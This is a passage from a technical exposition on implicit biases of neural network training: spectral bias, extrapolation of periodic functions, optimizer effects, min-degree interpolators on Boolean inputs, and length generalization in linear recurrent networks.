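Let r be the vector of a network's errors on the training inputs. If the kernel matrix K stays fixed, one step of gradient descent changes r to r − ηKr, where η is the learning rate with constants from the loss absorbed. Because K is symmetric, r is a sum of perpendicular eigenvectors of K, each of which K multiplies by its eigenvalue λ. Each step therefore multiplies that component of the error by 1 − ηλ, and after t small steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ exp(−ηλt) of it remains.

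At ηt = 5, a part with λ = 1 has 0.7% of its error left, while a part with λ = 0.01 has 95% left. The slower part reaches 0.7% only at ηt = 500. Larger steps can't close this gap, because the error in the faster part grows if η exceeds 2. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that the error of wide networks also splits into parts that shrink at different rates, each set by its λ.

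Slowly varying parts tend to have the large eigenvalues because multiplying r by K replaces each error with a weighted sum of the errors at similar inputs. The sum is large when the error varies slowly, since neighboring errors have the same sign, but positive and negative errors cancel when it varies rapidly. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenvectors are waves, and in a two-layer ReLU network the eigenvalue of a wave of high frequency κ falls like 1/κ². Doubling the frequency therefore quadruples the training time. With smooth activation functions the gap grows exponentially, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026).

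Networks don't always learn the slowest waves first. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes spectral bias more generally as a bias towards the strongest patterns in the dataset. If a network receives its inputs as sine features with frequencies near 20, the strongest patterns are waves with frequencies near 20.

### Experiments on the order of learning

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as large as the lowest. Random changes to the trained parameters also damaged the high frequencies most.

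In another experiment, they added a wave to the labels of handwritten digits as noise. Low-frequency noise worsened predictions on held-out digits. High-frequency noise had little effect on the best validation error, which the network reached early in training, but the error rose later as the network fit the noise. Learning low frequencies first therefore protected the network from high-frequency noise only if training stopped before the fit was exact.

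Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found that larger networks also learn low frequencies first on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Frequency here means how rapidly the output changes as the image changes, not how much fine detail the image contains. The researchers also compared a network with the Jacobi method, a standard iterative way of solving equations, on a problem from physics. The Jacobi method removed high-frequency errors first, so removing low-frequency errors first isn't a general property of iterative methods.

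These results leave open whether low frequencies are always better. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias in image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class.

Uneven data density can change the order in which a network learns different frequencies. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) showed in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* that, for inputs on a circle, learning a wave of frequency κ in a region with data density p takes time proportional to κ²/p. They trained a two-layer network on three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, and it learned 1.96 and 3.89 times as fast in the two denser regions as in the sparsest one.

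By this rule, frequency 10 in the densest region takes as long as frequency 5 in the sparsest. A network that trains long enough to learn a slow signal where data are sparse may already have fit noise where data are dense. Where the density is zero, the predicted time is infinite, so training may never learn the target there.

### Learning order and the choice of exact fit

Descriptions of spectral bias often merge two claims, one about which parts of the target a network learns first and one about which exact fit it eventually reaches. The same eigenvalues appear in both claims, but either effect can occur without the other.

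Suppose a model can produce only functions of the form a·cos x + b·cos 3x, and its kernel gives the two waves eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01. The training inputs are 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, with labels 1, 0, −1 and 0. Both waves match these labels, so the model fits the data whenever a + b = 1. Gradient descent from zero increases a and b in a constant ratio of 100 to 1, so it doesn't learn one wave before the other, but it still selects one exact fit, approximately 0.99 cos x + 0.01 cos 3x. At x = π/4 this fit predicts 0.69, whereas cos 3x, which also fits the data, gives −0.71.

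Now suppose the labels come from cos x + cos 3x at eight evenly spaced inputs. The two waves differ on these inputs, and training learns cos x 100 times as fast as cos 3x. But the model has only one exact fit, so the order in which it learns the waves does not affect the final function.

The selected fit minimizes the kernel norm. If a function is a sum of parts with sizes aᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, its squared kernel norm is

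Σ aᵢ²/λᵢ.

A part with λ = 0.01 therefore receives 100 times the penalty of a part of the same size with λ = 1. *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks* (Zhang, Xu and Luo, 2019) derived a norm of this kind for wide two-layer ReLU networks. *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization* (2020) explains that, in one dimension, the resulting fit is a mixture of two kinds of curve. The first arises when the eigenvalues fall like 1/κ², so the norm penalizes squared slope and the fit joins the points with straight lines. The second is a cubic spline, which arises when the eigenvalues fall like 1/κ⁴ and the norm penalizes squared curvature.

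The spline result of Jin and Montúfar connects the order of learning with the final fit. After t steps, the difference h between the current and the untrained function approximately minimizes

Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (1/ηt) ∫ h″(x)²/ζ(x) dx.

Early in training, the curvature penalty is strong, so the function stays smooth and misses some labels. As t grows, the penalty weakens until the function fits every label. The penalty then only determines which exact fit training selects.

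A preference for low frequencies doesn't determine predictions beyond the data. With the single training example (2, 6) used earlier, the kernel of the ReLU network without bias terms predicts 15 at x = 5. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) also penalizes high frequencies, but it predicts 0.07 because its predictions return to zero away from the data. The two kernels penalize a function that keeps growing by different amounts.

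### New inputs from the same distribution

The eigenvectors of K describe errors on the training inputs only. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (Bowman and Montúfar, 2022) extends the analysis to every input the training distribution could produce. When an infinitely wide network is trained by gradient flow on unlimited data, its error splits into eigenfunctions of the kernel, and the part with eigenvalue λ shrinks like exp(−λt). Bowman and Montúfar proved that finite networks trained on finite data stay close to this behavior for a limited time.

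The result in *Spectral biases* (Montúfar, 2024) requires a bounded target, a network that starts at the zero function, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. At each time t up to T, the mean squared difference from the ideal error is at most t²ε if, ignoring logarithms and constants, there are at least T²/ε² examples and the width is at least T⁴/ε². The width needs to grow only in proportion to the number of examples, whereas typical results of this kind require it to grow much faster.

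The guarantee still requires many examples for slow parts. Learning every part with an eigenvalue of at least λ takes a time of about 1/λ, and the theorem requires about 1/(λ⁶ε²) examples to cover that much training. For λ = 0.01 that is 10¹²/ε², though networks may need far fewer in practice.

"Outside the training set" here means new inputs from the same distribution. The theorem averages the error over that distribution, so regions where training inputs never occur do not affect the average. The theorem also requires training to stop at time T, so it describes the order of learning rather than which exact fit is selected.

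### When the test distribution changes

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated the average error when the training and test inputs come from different distributions. Let ψᵢ be the kernel's eigenfunctions. Under the training distribution, each has a mean square of 1 and the average product of any two is zero. The test distribution enters through the overlap matrix

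Oᵢⱼ = average of ψᵢ(x)ψⱼ(x) over the test inputs.

If the remaining error in part i is eᵢ, the squared test error is Σᵢⱼ eᵢOᵢⱼeⱼ. Without a shift, O is the identity matrix, so the squared test error is the sum of the eᵢ². With a shift, a part that was almost learned in training can still account for most of the test error.

For example, the fifth-degree Legendre polynomial, scaled to have a mean square of 1 between −1 and 1, is about 5,580 at x = 3. An error of 0.001 in its coefficient is too small to notice inside the training range but changes the prediction at x = 3 by about 5.6.

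A shift can also reduce the error, if the test inputs fall mostly where the fit is already good. Canatar and colleagues showed both effects with images of the digits 8 and 9. They kept the same 1,000 images but changed how often each appeared in the test. The errors of trained networks closely matched the theory. This is good evidence for the formula when the frequencies of familiar images change, but it doesn't test images of a new kind.

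The derivation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that isn't fully rigorous. It also assumes a fixed kernel, and applying the formula requires knowing the test distribution.

### Continuing a wave

Periodic functions are a demanding test because a short stretch of a wave looks like many other functions. Between −π and π, sin x differs by at most 0.007 from the polynomial

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!.

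At x = 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) bounds how well any method can use noisy data to tell two such functions apart. For this pair, with 100 examples from the training interval and noise of standard deviation 0.1, no test can be right more than about 53% of the time for both possible sources of the labels. Examples just beyond the interval help much more, because the functions separate quickly there.

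Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that ReLU and tanh networks can't extrapolate simple periodic functions, even with perfect labels. As described earlier, a ReLU network must eventually follow a straight line. A tanh network levels off, like a sigmoid one. Learning low frequencies first doesn't change this, because even a network that fits the wave perfectly inside the interval must eventually depart from it outside.

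Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 0.3% inside the training interval and 155.9% outside, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 100%. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both intervals. This network had a much easier task because one of its inputs was the answer and the test inputs covered the same circle as the training inputs.

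Pretrained models also depended on the input format. Giving TabPFN, a model for tabular data, the sine and cosine as inputs reduced its error from 226.2% to 0.1% without changing its weights. TimesFM, a forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9% from the raw values alone. But it also predicted a sine when the data came from the polynomial, so its periodic bias helped only when the true function was periodic.

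Ziyin and colleagues proposed building periodicity into the units with the activation function x + sin² x. Its slope, 1 + sin 2x, is never negative, so the function rises along a straight line with periodic ripples. They reported success on periodic functions and applied the method to temperature and financial data. But Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, found that this and other periodic activations consistently failed on their benchmark, even when training could adjust the period, and that older sequence models did better.

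A network with a periodic activation can continue a periodic function correctly beyond the data, but training still has to find the right frequency. For example, sin(1.01x) stays within about 0.03 of sin x between −π and π, but the two waves are exactly out of phase after 50 periods.

Canatar and colleagues found a similar difficulty with a kernel built entirely from waves that share the target's period. When trained on a limited interval, the model matched the target inside that interval with one example per frequency in the kernel, but needed 250 per frequency to match the target outside it. On a short interval, the waves look so alike that some eigenvalues are nearly zero. When the training inputs came from a normal distribution, which has no sharp edge, four examples per frequency were enough.

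### Changing the bias with the optimizer or the features

Some optimizers almost remove the order of learning. The Levenberg–Marquardt method multiplies the gradient by (μI + JᵀJ)⁻¹ before each step, where the rows of J are the gradients of the network's outputs on the training inputs and μ is a small constant. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* that the error in each part then shrinks at the rate λ/(λ + μ) instead of λ. With μ = 0.01 and ηt = 5, the part with λ = 1 still has 0.7% of its error left, but the part with λ = 0.01 has only 8% instead of 95%.

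With a fixed kernel, this method still reaches the same exact fit as gradient descent. Each update is a weighted sum of the rows of J, so the nearest-fit rule from linear regression still applies. The method greatly changes the order of learning but leaves the final predictions unchanged, both inside and outside the range of the data. Other ways of rescaling the gradient can change the final fit, as Adam does in linear regression. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) illustrates this with networks that fit the same points but make different predictions between those points.

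In practical networks the kernel changes during training, so learning every frequency faster can have other effects. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits from unusually large starting weights, which made test accuracy rise long after training accuracy. Levenberg–Marquardt shortened the delay but reached a lower final test accuracy than Adam-type optimizers. Switching to a first-order optimizer partway through training restored the accuracy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Levenberg–Marquardt moves quickly through the regime where the kernel is nearly fixed but then stays close to that regime, while good generalization requires learning new features.

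*Spectral Reach* (2026) also found that feature-learning networks learn weak parts of the target that networks with frozen features don't. The eigenvalues change as the features change, which helps learning continue, although the paper treats this as a secondary cause.

For matrix factorization, *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) concludes that no single ranking of optimizers by their bias towards low rank is adequate. Muon, for example, learns weak components quickly but can also quickly remove components that the data don't support.

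An optimizer can also change which inputs a feature responds to without changing the final training loss. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) proves this for a single ReLU unit trained on unlimited data, with a target that depends equally on every input direction once we rescale the directions to equal variance. Multiplying the gradient by a higher power of the input covariance makes the unit respond more to the directions in which the original inputs vary most. Units trained with different powers have the same loss on the training distribution, but their errors can differ on test inputs that vary in other directions.

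## Boolean functions and the lowest-degree solution

For inputs made of bits, degree plays much the same role as frequency for continuous inputs. A monomial is a product of distinct bits, such as x₁x₂x₃, and its degree is the number of bits in it. If each bit is 1 or −1, flipping any bit of a monomial flips its sign, so high-degree monomials often change sign between similar inputs. When part of the input space is missing from the training data, several kinds of network select the exact fit with the least weight on high-degree monomials.

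*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a setting called generalization on the unseen. The model trains on every string of d bits outside a withheld region and fits all the training labels exactly, so its outputs in that region depend only on its architecture and training procedure.

### Degree profiles and the three voters

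Every function of ±1 bits can be written as a sum of monomials in exactly one way. The coefficient of a monomial is the average, over all strings, of the function times the monomial. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The degree profile of a function lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from highest to lowest. For the majority vote it is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). One profile is lower than another if it has the smaller value at the first place where they differ. The min-degree interpolator is the exact fit with the lowest profile. It is unique because the average of two different fits with the same profile would also fit and have a lower profile.

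Several interpolators can have the same highest degree, even though only one is the min-degree interpolator. For example, if x₁ is always 1 in training and the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄, then x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₂ + x₃x₄ both fit the data and have degree 2. Only the second is the min-degree interpolator, because it also replaces the degree-2 term x₁x₂ with the degree-1 term x₂.

Now suppose that a model learns the majority vote from data in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0 for every training string, which means x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Multiplying by x₃ gives x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃, so we can replace the degree-3 term without changing the fit. The result is the min-degree interpolator:

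½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, the majority is −1 however voter 3 votes, but the min-degree interpolator gives 1 if x₃ = 1 and −3 if x₃ = −1.

The fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients outputs 0 on both unseen strings, because that sum equals the function's mean squared output. Its sum is 0.75, compared with 2 for the min-degree interpolator.

The two fits also have different errors. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) had earlier proposed the low-degree bias for the case where one bit is frozen at 1 during training. In one of its examples, the frozen bit is x₂, and the label is x₂x₃ if x₁ = 1 and x₃x₄ if x₁ = −1. The min-degree interpolator ignores x₂. Half its mean squared error over all strings equals the influence of x₂, the probability that flipping x₂ changes the label, which is 1/2 here. The fit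 that outputs 0 whenever x₂ = −1 has half the mean squared error of the min-degree interpolator. In experiments, the errors of fully connected networks and Transformers closely followed the influence.

### Why high degrees are expensive

A random features model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Training changes only the N output weights aᵢ. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the shortest vector a, as in linear regression.

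The entries of wᵢ and the bias bᵢ have variance 1/d. There are about d^k/k! monomials of low degree k, and by symmetry all of them have the same expected squared coefficient in a random feature. These squares can't add up to more than the feature's mean square, which stays bounded as d grows, so each is at most of order d^(−k). Building a high-degree monomial from such features therefore takes large output weights. With very many features,

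‖a‖² ≈ Σ c_T²/λ_k,

where c_T is the coefficient of monomial T, k is its degree and λ_k is of order d^(−k). This has the same form as the kernel norm in the section on spectral bias, with monomials in place of waves.

Take the target x₁x₂ and withhold the strings where both bits are −1. Every exact fit that uses only these bits has the form

αx₁x₂ + (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

If the penalty on a monomial of degree k is exactly d^k times its squared coefficient, the fit with the smallest total penalty has remaining weight α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)², which Abbe and colleagues call leakage. This is about 0.12 for d = 15 and 0.05 for d = 40.

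They proved that the leakage vanishes as N and then d go to infinity, so the model approaches the min-degree interpolator. The proof assumes that the target and the withheld region depend on only a fixed number of the d bits, which makes the target sparse. It also assumes that the activation function produces monomials of every degree up to that number at the full rate d^(−k).

Some activation functions don't meet this condition. With σ(z) = z², degree 1 has no advantage over degree 2. With ReLU, an odd degree of 3 or more has little advantage over the next even degree. In one experiment, the target was x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅ and x₀ was frozen at 1. A model with the activation (1 + z)⁶ learned the min-degree interpolator x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅. The ReLU model also replaced x₀x₁x₂ with x₁x₂, but it gave equal weight to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅.

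### Linear networks with a frozen bit

If the target is linear and the bit x_k is always 1 in training, a linear model can represent the bit's effect with its constant term, its weight on x_k, or both. Suppose the target is 3x_k. In ordinary linear regression the two parameters have the same gradient, so training from zero gives 1.5 + 1.5x_k, which predicts 0 at x_k = −1. The min-degree interpolator is the constant 3. The correct value at x_k = −1 is −3, so the squared error there is 9 for linear regression and 36 for the min-degree interpolator.

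Abbe and colleagues proved that under gradient flow, diagonal linear networks with at least two layers and a single output bias get arbitrarily close to the min-degree interpolator if their random starting weights are small enough. The starting weights can be larger in deeper networks. The output bias has a large gradient from the start, while the gradient of each parameter attached to x_k is multiplied by that coordinate's other parameters, which are tiny. The bias therefore fits almost the whole constant before these parameters can grow.

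They proved the same result for two-layer fully connected linear networks in the limit of vanishing initialization scale, assuming that the target depends on at least one unfrozen bit and that the second layer's weights start out large enough relative to the first layer's weights and biases. For deeper networks, the result is a conjecture supported by an experiment with four layers.

### Experiments with 15 bits

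Abbe and colleagues then trained nonlinear models on every 15-bit string outside the withheld region and measured the coefficients of the learned functions. They used three targets:

| Target | Withheld strings | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀ | x₀x₁x₂ = −1 | x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁ |
| x₀x₁ | x₀ = x₁ = −1 | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
| Sum of the 15 products of three neighboring bits, in a cycle | x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = −1 | The same sum with x₀x₁x₂ replaced by x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1 |

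For the first target, the min-degree interpolator has exactly the wrong sign on every withheld string.

In averages over ten runs, a random features model and a Transformer encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, both came very close to the min-degree interpolator for all three targets. A four-hidden-layer fully connected network and a very wide two-layer network that learns its features both showed a weaker bias, with more leakage. Larger learning rates increased the leakage in the four-hidden-layer network, but α stayed below 0.5 at every rate where training was stable.

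Embedding the second target in 40 bits instead of 15 reduced the leakage of the random features model, as the theory predicts. It made little difference to the other three models, which can learn which bits matter.

### Exceptions among Transformers

The bias can disappear when the target depends on almost every input bit. In one experiment, the target was x₀x₁x₂x₃ and x₀ was frozen at 1. With no other bits in the input, the Transformer almost recovered the true function. With a few irrelevant bits added, it learned x₁x₂x₃ instead.

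*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer exception. A Transformer learned the logical AND of 20 bits with values 0 and 1, which is 1 only if every bit is 1. The training strings were either all ones or had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, while the test strings could have a 0 only among the last five. A min-degree interpolator never depends on bits that are constant in training, so it would label every test string 1. The Transformer labeled them all correctly.

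Zhou and colleagues explain this result by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest program in a language built from operations that Transformers perform easily. One line in this language computes the AND by searching for a 0 anywhere in the string. A program that ignored the last five positions would be longer and fit the training data no better.

Abbe and colleagues regard such results as boundary cases that disappear once the input contains enough irrelevant bits. Their experiments support this for encoders, but Zhou and colleagues trained a decoder, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, on only 16 distinct strings. Comparing the two sets of experiments therefore doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant bits.

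This restriction, called causal attention, can weaken the bias by itself. Abbe and colleagues trained Transformers with causal attention on products of two bits out of 16, with one of the two frozen at 1. Without position embeddings, which encode each bit's position, the leakage was 0.55 for x₀x₁ with x₀ frozen and 0.47 for x₁₄x₁₅ with x₁₅ frozen. In the other six placements it was at most 0.15. With position embeddings, the highest leakage was 0.17. Language models normally use causal attention, so the encoder results may not apply to them.

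### Why parity fails on strings with more −1s

The parity of k bits is their product, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Since multiplying by 1 changes nothing, a string that is mostly 1s is effectively a short one. Training only on strings with at most r entries equal to −1 is therefore a simple model of training on short inputs.

Any r + 1 bits in such a training string include at least one 1, so the product of their factors (xᵢ − 1) is zero. Expanding this product expresses a monomial of degree r + 1 through monomials of lower degree. Repeating the step reduces any target to a function of degree at most r that fits the same data. There are exactly as many monomials of degree at most r as there are training strings, so only one such function exists. For the parity of k bits, of which s are −1, it is

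f_r = Σ (−2)^i · C(s, i), summed from i = 0 to r,

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from s. If s is at most r, this is the full binomial expansion of (1 − 2)^s = (−1)^s, which is the parity. For larger s, the expansion is missing its last terms. With r = 2, the values are:

| Number of −1s | Parity | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
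| 3 | −1 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 17 |
| 5 | −1 | 31 |

Abbe and colleagues proved that the mean squared error over all strings exceeds C(k − 1, r)². For k = 15 bits and r = 6, this bound is about nine million, while always predicting 0 gives an error of 1.

This bound applies to the min-degree interpolator. The convergence theorem for random features doesn't cover the parity of all the bits, because that target isn't sparse. The evidence about networks comes from an experiment on 15-bit parity with the four-layer network. Lowering the limit on the number of −1s reduced the weight on the full product and increased the weight on low-degree monomials.

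### Inputs that are not bits

The low-degree rule depends partly on how the inputs are encoded. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) examines random features models with real-valued inputs. If the number of inputs is fixed and the random weights and biases shrink towards zero, the model still converges to a fit of the lowest possible degree. The proof assumes a polynomial activation function with all coefficients nonzero. Several fits may share the lowest degree, and the model doesn't always select the simplest. For the target x₂² + x₂ + 1 with x₁ frozen at 1, it learned a quadratic that also depended on x₁.

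With weights of the usual size and many inputs, the rule can fail even for a constant target. If the target is 1, the activation is (1 + z)², and x₁ is always 1 in training, the model converges to 0.4x₁ + 0.6, so it predicts 3 instead of 1 at x₁ = 6. In simulations with 15 inputs, ReLU gave a similar result, while the sigmoid activation almost recovered the constant.

When the inputs are bits, different monomials are orthogonal, meaning their average product is zero, so the norm splits into a separate term for each monomial. With general inputs, the contributions of different monomials interact. Monomials are also orthogonal when the inputs are roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. Pushkin and colleagues proved that the low-degree rule holds for sparse targets with these inputs.

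They also trained a Transformer on the product x₁x₂, where each input could be −1, 0 or 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ was always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. The Transformer's coefficients were instead close to those of a degree-4 polynomial,

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

For these inputs, this equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so the Transformer may have found a rule that is simple in a way that degree doesn't measure. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but the weight on x₁x₂ was still substantial.

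### From few dimensions to many

Freezing many bits at once models the case where test problems are larger than training problems. In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider training strings in which only the first N₀ of N bits vary and the rest are always 1. At test time, all N bits vary. The training data contain no information about how the later bits affect the label. Averaged over all possible labelings of the unseen strings, every classifier has the same error rate, so generalizing to them requires some assumption about the target.

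The low-degree assumption is wrong whenever the target depends on a frozen bit, because the min-degree interpolator ignores all frozen bits. But degree depends on the building blocks the model uses to form functions, which a designer can choose. For example, if the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂ is frozen at 1, the min-degree interpolator in the usual monomials is 4x₁ + 3. If the model can instead form only functions a + b·u, with u = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, the data require a = 0 and b = 5, which recovers the target exactly.

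Chen and colleagues use this target as an example, but they also give the model the perpendicular combination 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂ as an input. By their definition, the min-degree interpolator is then 4x₁ + 3 again, because it has less weight on degree 1. Rotating the inputs is therefore not enough, and the rotated inputs must also exclude the perpendicular combination.

Position embeddings can restrict a model in a similar way. Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified attention model. If the last −1 in a string is at position n, the model outputs a weighted sum of the bits up to position n, where the weight on bit i depends only on i and n. Suppose the target is always the bit just before the last −1. Absolute position embeddings give each position its own parameters. When training starts from a vanishing initialization, the weights linking positions beyond N₀ end at zero, so the model fails on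 longer strings.

With relative position embeddings, the weight depends only on the distance n − i. Training on three varying bits then determines the weight for a distance of one, and the same weight applies at positions 9 and 10. This works only if every distance the target uses appears in the training data. By choosing these embeddings, the designer in effect assumes that the same rule applies at every position.

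### Curricula and symmetry penalties

A curriculum presents training examples in order of difficulty. Abbe and colleagues designed a degree curriculum that uses the low-degree bias to make parity easier to learn. The model first trains on the strings with the fewest −1s, and the limit on the number of −1s is raised each time the training loss becomes low. At each stage, the model can learn a low-degree fit and start the next stage from its monomials.

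With the same data, the curriculum reduced the number of examples a network needed to learn 16-bit parity. It also enabled a network to learn 30-bit parity, which ordinary training failed to do even with 100,000 examples. Training withheld no region of the inputs, so these results concern how easily a network learns parity, not how it extrapolates.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, explain why strings with few −1s help in learning parities. If the bits are independent with mean μ, the covariance between a k-bit parity and one of its own bits is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), and its covariance with any other bit is zero. For uniformly random bits, μ = 0 and both covariances are zero when k is at least 2. For μ = 0.8 and k = 6, the parity's covariance with each of its own bits is about 0.12, so the gradient can show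 which bits belong to the parity.

They proved that a curriculum helps when the data mix a small fraction of such strings with uniformly random ones. If that fraction is below d^(−4), a two-layer ReLU network learns a parity of a fixed number of bits in about d steps when it is trained on those strings first. Without the curriculum, fully connected networks of similar size need at least about d² steps if the parity has six or more bits. The proof uses layer-by-layer training, and the lower bound assumes large batches and noisy gradients.

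Changing the training objective can change which fit is selected. For the cyclic target in the table of experiments, the min-degree interpolator replaces x₀x₁x₂ with an expression that equals 7 on the withheld strings, where the correct value is −1. These strings are one eighth of all inputs, so the mean squared error over all inputs is 8²/8 = 8. The Transformer's measured error was close to this, at 8.14.

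Abbe and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared difference between the network's outputs on a random string and on a random reordering of its bits. The network recovered most of the missing term, and its error fell to 0.95. The penalty needs no extra labels, but using it requires knowing that the target has some symmetry. Here the penalty encouraged more symmetry than the target has, since the target stays the same under cyclic shifts but not under every reordering.

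## Sequences longer than those in training

In the previous section, frozen bits represented the missing part of a longer input. Recurrent networks and Transformers accept sequences of any length, so we can train them on short sequences and test the same parameters on longer ones.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a list of d numbers, its hidden state, between steps. In a linear recurrent network, the state s starts at zero and follows

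s_t = A·s_{t−1} + B·x_t, with output C·s_t.

Training adjusts the d × d matrix A, the column B and the row C. After k steps, the output is

CB·x_k + CAB·x_{k−1} + CA²B·x_{k−2} + … + CA^{k−1}B·x₁.

The coefficient CA^jB gives the effect of an input from j steps ago. Training on sequences of length k involves only the first k coefficients, but predictions for longer sequences also depend on later ones.

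### A fit that fails one step later

In *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022) studied a target that depends only on the latest input, y = w·x_k. With unlimited random data, the loss is zero exactly when CB = w and the next k − 1 coefficients are zero. The network is correct at every length only if all later coefficients are also zero.

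Suppose the network has three hidden units. B puts each new input into the first unit. A moves the content of the first unit to the second, the second to the third, and the third back to the first. C multiplies the content of the first unit by w to give the output. Each input then returns to the first unit every three steps, so the coefficients are w, 0, 0, w, 0, 0, w and so on. The network is exact up to length 3, but at length 4 it outputs w(x₄ + x₁). With w = 2 and the inputs 5, 1, 1, 3, it gives 16 instead of 6.

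The same construction with d units is exact up to length d, so no amount of training data up to that length can rule it out, but longer sequences do. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, A^d is a linear combination of I, A, …, A^{d−1}, so CA^{d+1}B is a linear combination of CAB, …, CA^dB. If k is greater than d, zero loss makes CAB, …, CA^dB all zero, so CA^{d+1}B is also zero. Repeating this step shows that every later coefficient is zero. A three-unit network that fits this target at length 4 is therefore correct at every length, whichever algorithm trained it.

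### Why gradient descent avoids the cyclic shift

When k is at most d, the network's outputs on longer sequences depend on which exact fit training selects. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues proved that, for positive w and k greater than 2, if gradient descent starts with A symmetric and B = Cᵀ and converges to zero loss, the network is correct at every length.

The first step of the proof is that training preserves the symmetry. If A = Aᵀ and B = Cᵀ, the gradient for B is the transpose of the gradient for C, and the gradient for A is symmetric, so both conditions still hold after the update. At zero loss, the coefficient for an input from two steps ago is zero, and symmetry turns it into a squared length:

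0 = CA²B = BᵀAᵀAB = ‖AB‖².

Hence AB = 0, and every coefficient CA^jB with j ≥ 1 contains this factor.

The cyclic shift isn't symmetric, so gradient descent can't reach it from such a start. A need not be zero, because it can still act on parts of the state that get no input through B. The proof requires k > 2 because at length 2 only BᵀAB has to be zero, and its positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, if A = diag(1, −1) and B = Cᵀ = (1, 1)ᵀ, then CAB is 0 but CA²B is 2.

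A very small loss on short sequences does not guarantee a small loss on longer ones, even with symmetric weights. In one example from the paper, a unit that doubles its value at every step is weakly connected to the input and output. If its contribution to CB is 0.001, the loss at length 3 is only about 10⁻⁵, but an input from 20 steps ago has a coefficient of about 1,049.

Networks with 30 hidden units trained on sequences of length 5 also performed well at length 15. This held for linear networks and for two nonlinear types, LSTM and GRU, trained with Adam from ordinary, non-symmetric initializations. When training included wrong targets for later steps, the networks still fit length 5 but failed on longer sequences, so all three types can fit the length-5 sequences exactly and extrapolate poorly.

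### Teachers with memory

In *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022) studied a harder target than one that ignores the past. One linear recurrent network, the teacher, generates the labels for another, the student. The teacher's state has m numbers, and the student's state has more than k, the length of the training sequences. They proved that the student matches the teacher at every length if k is greater than 2m, both networks have a symmetric transition matrix A, the input and output matrices satisfy B = Cᵀ in the teacher and in the student at initialization, and gradient flow reaches zero loss.

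With these symmetries, each coefficient has the form

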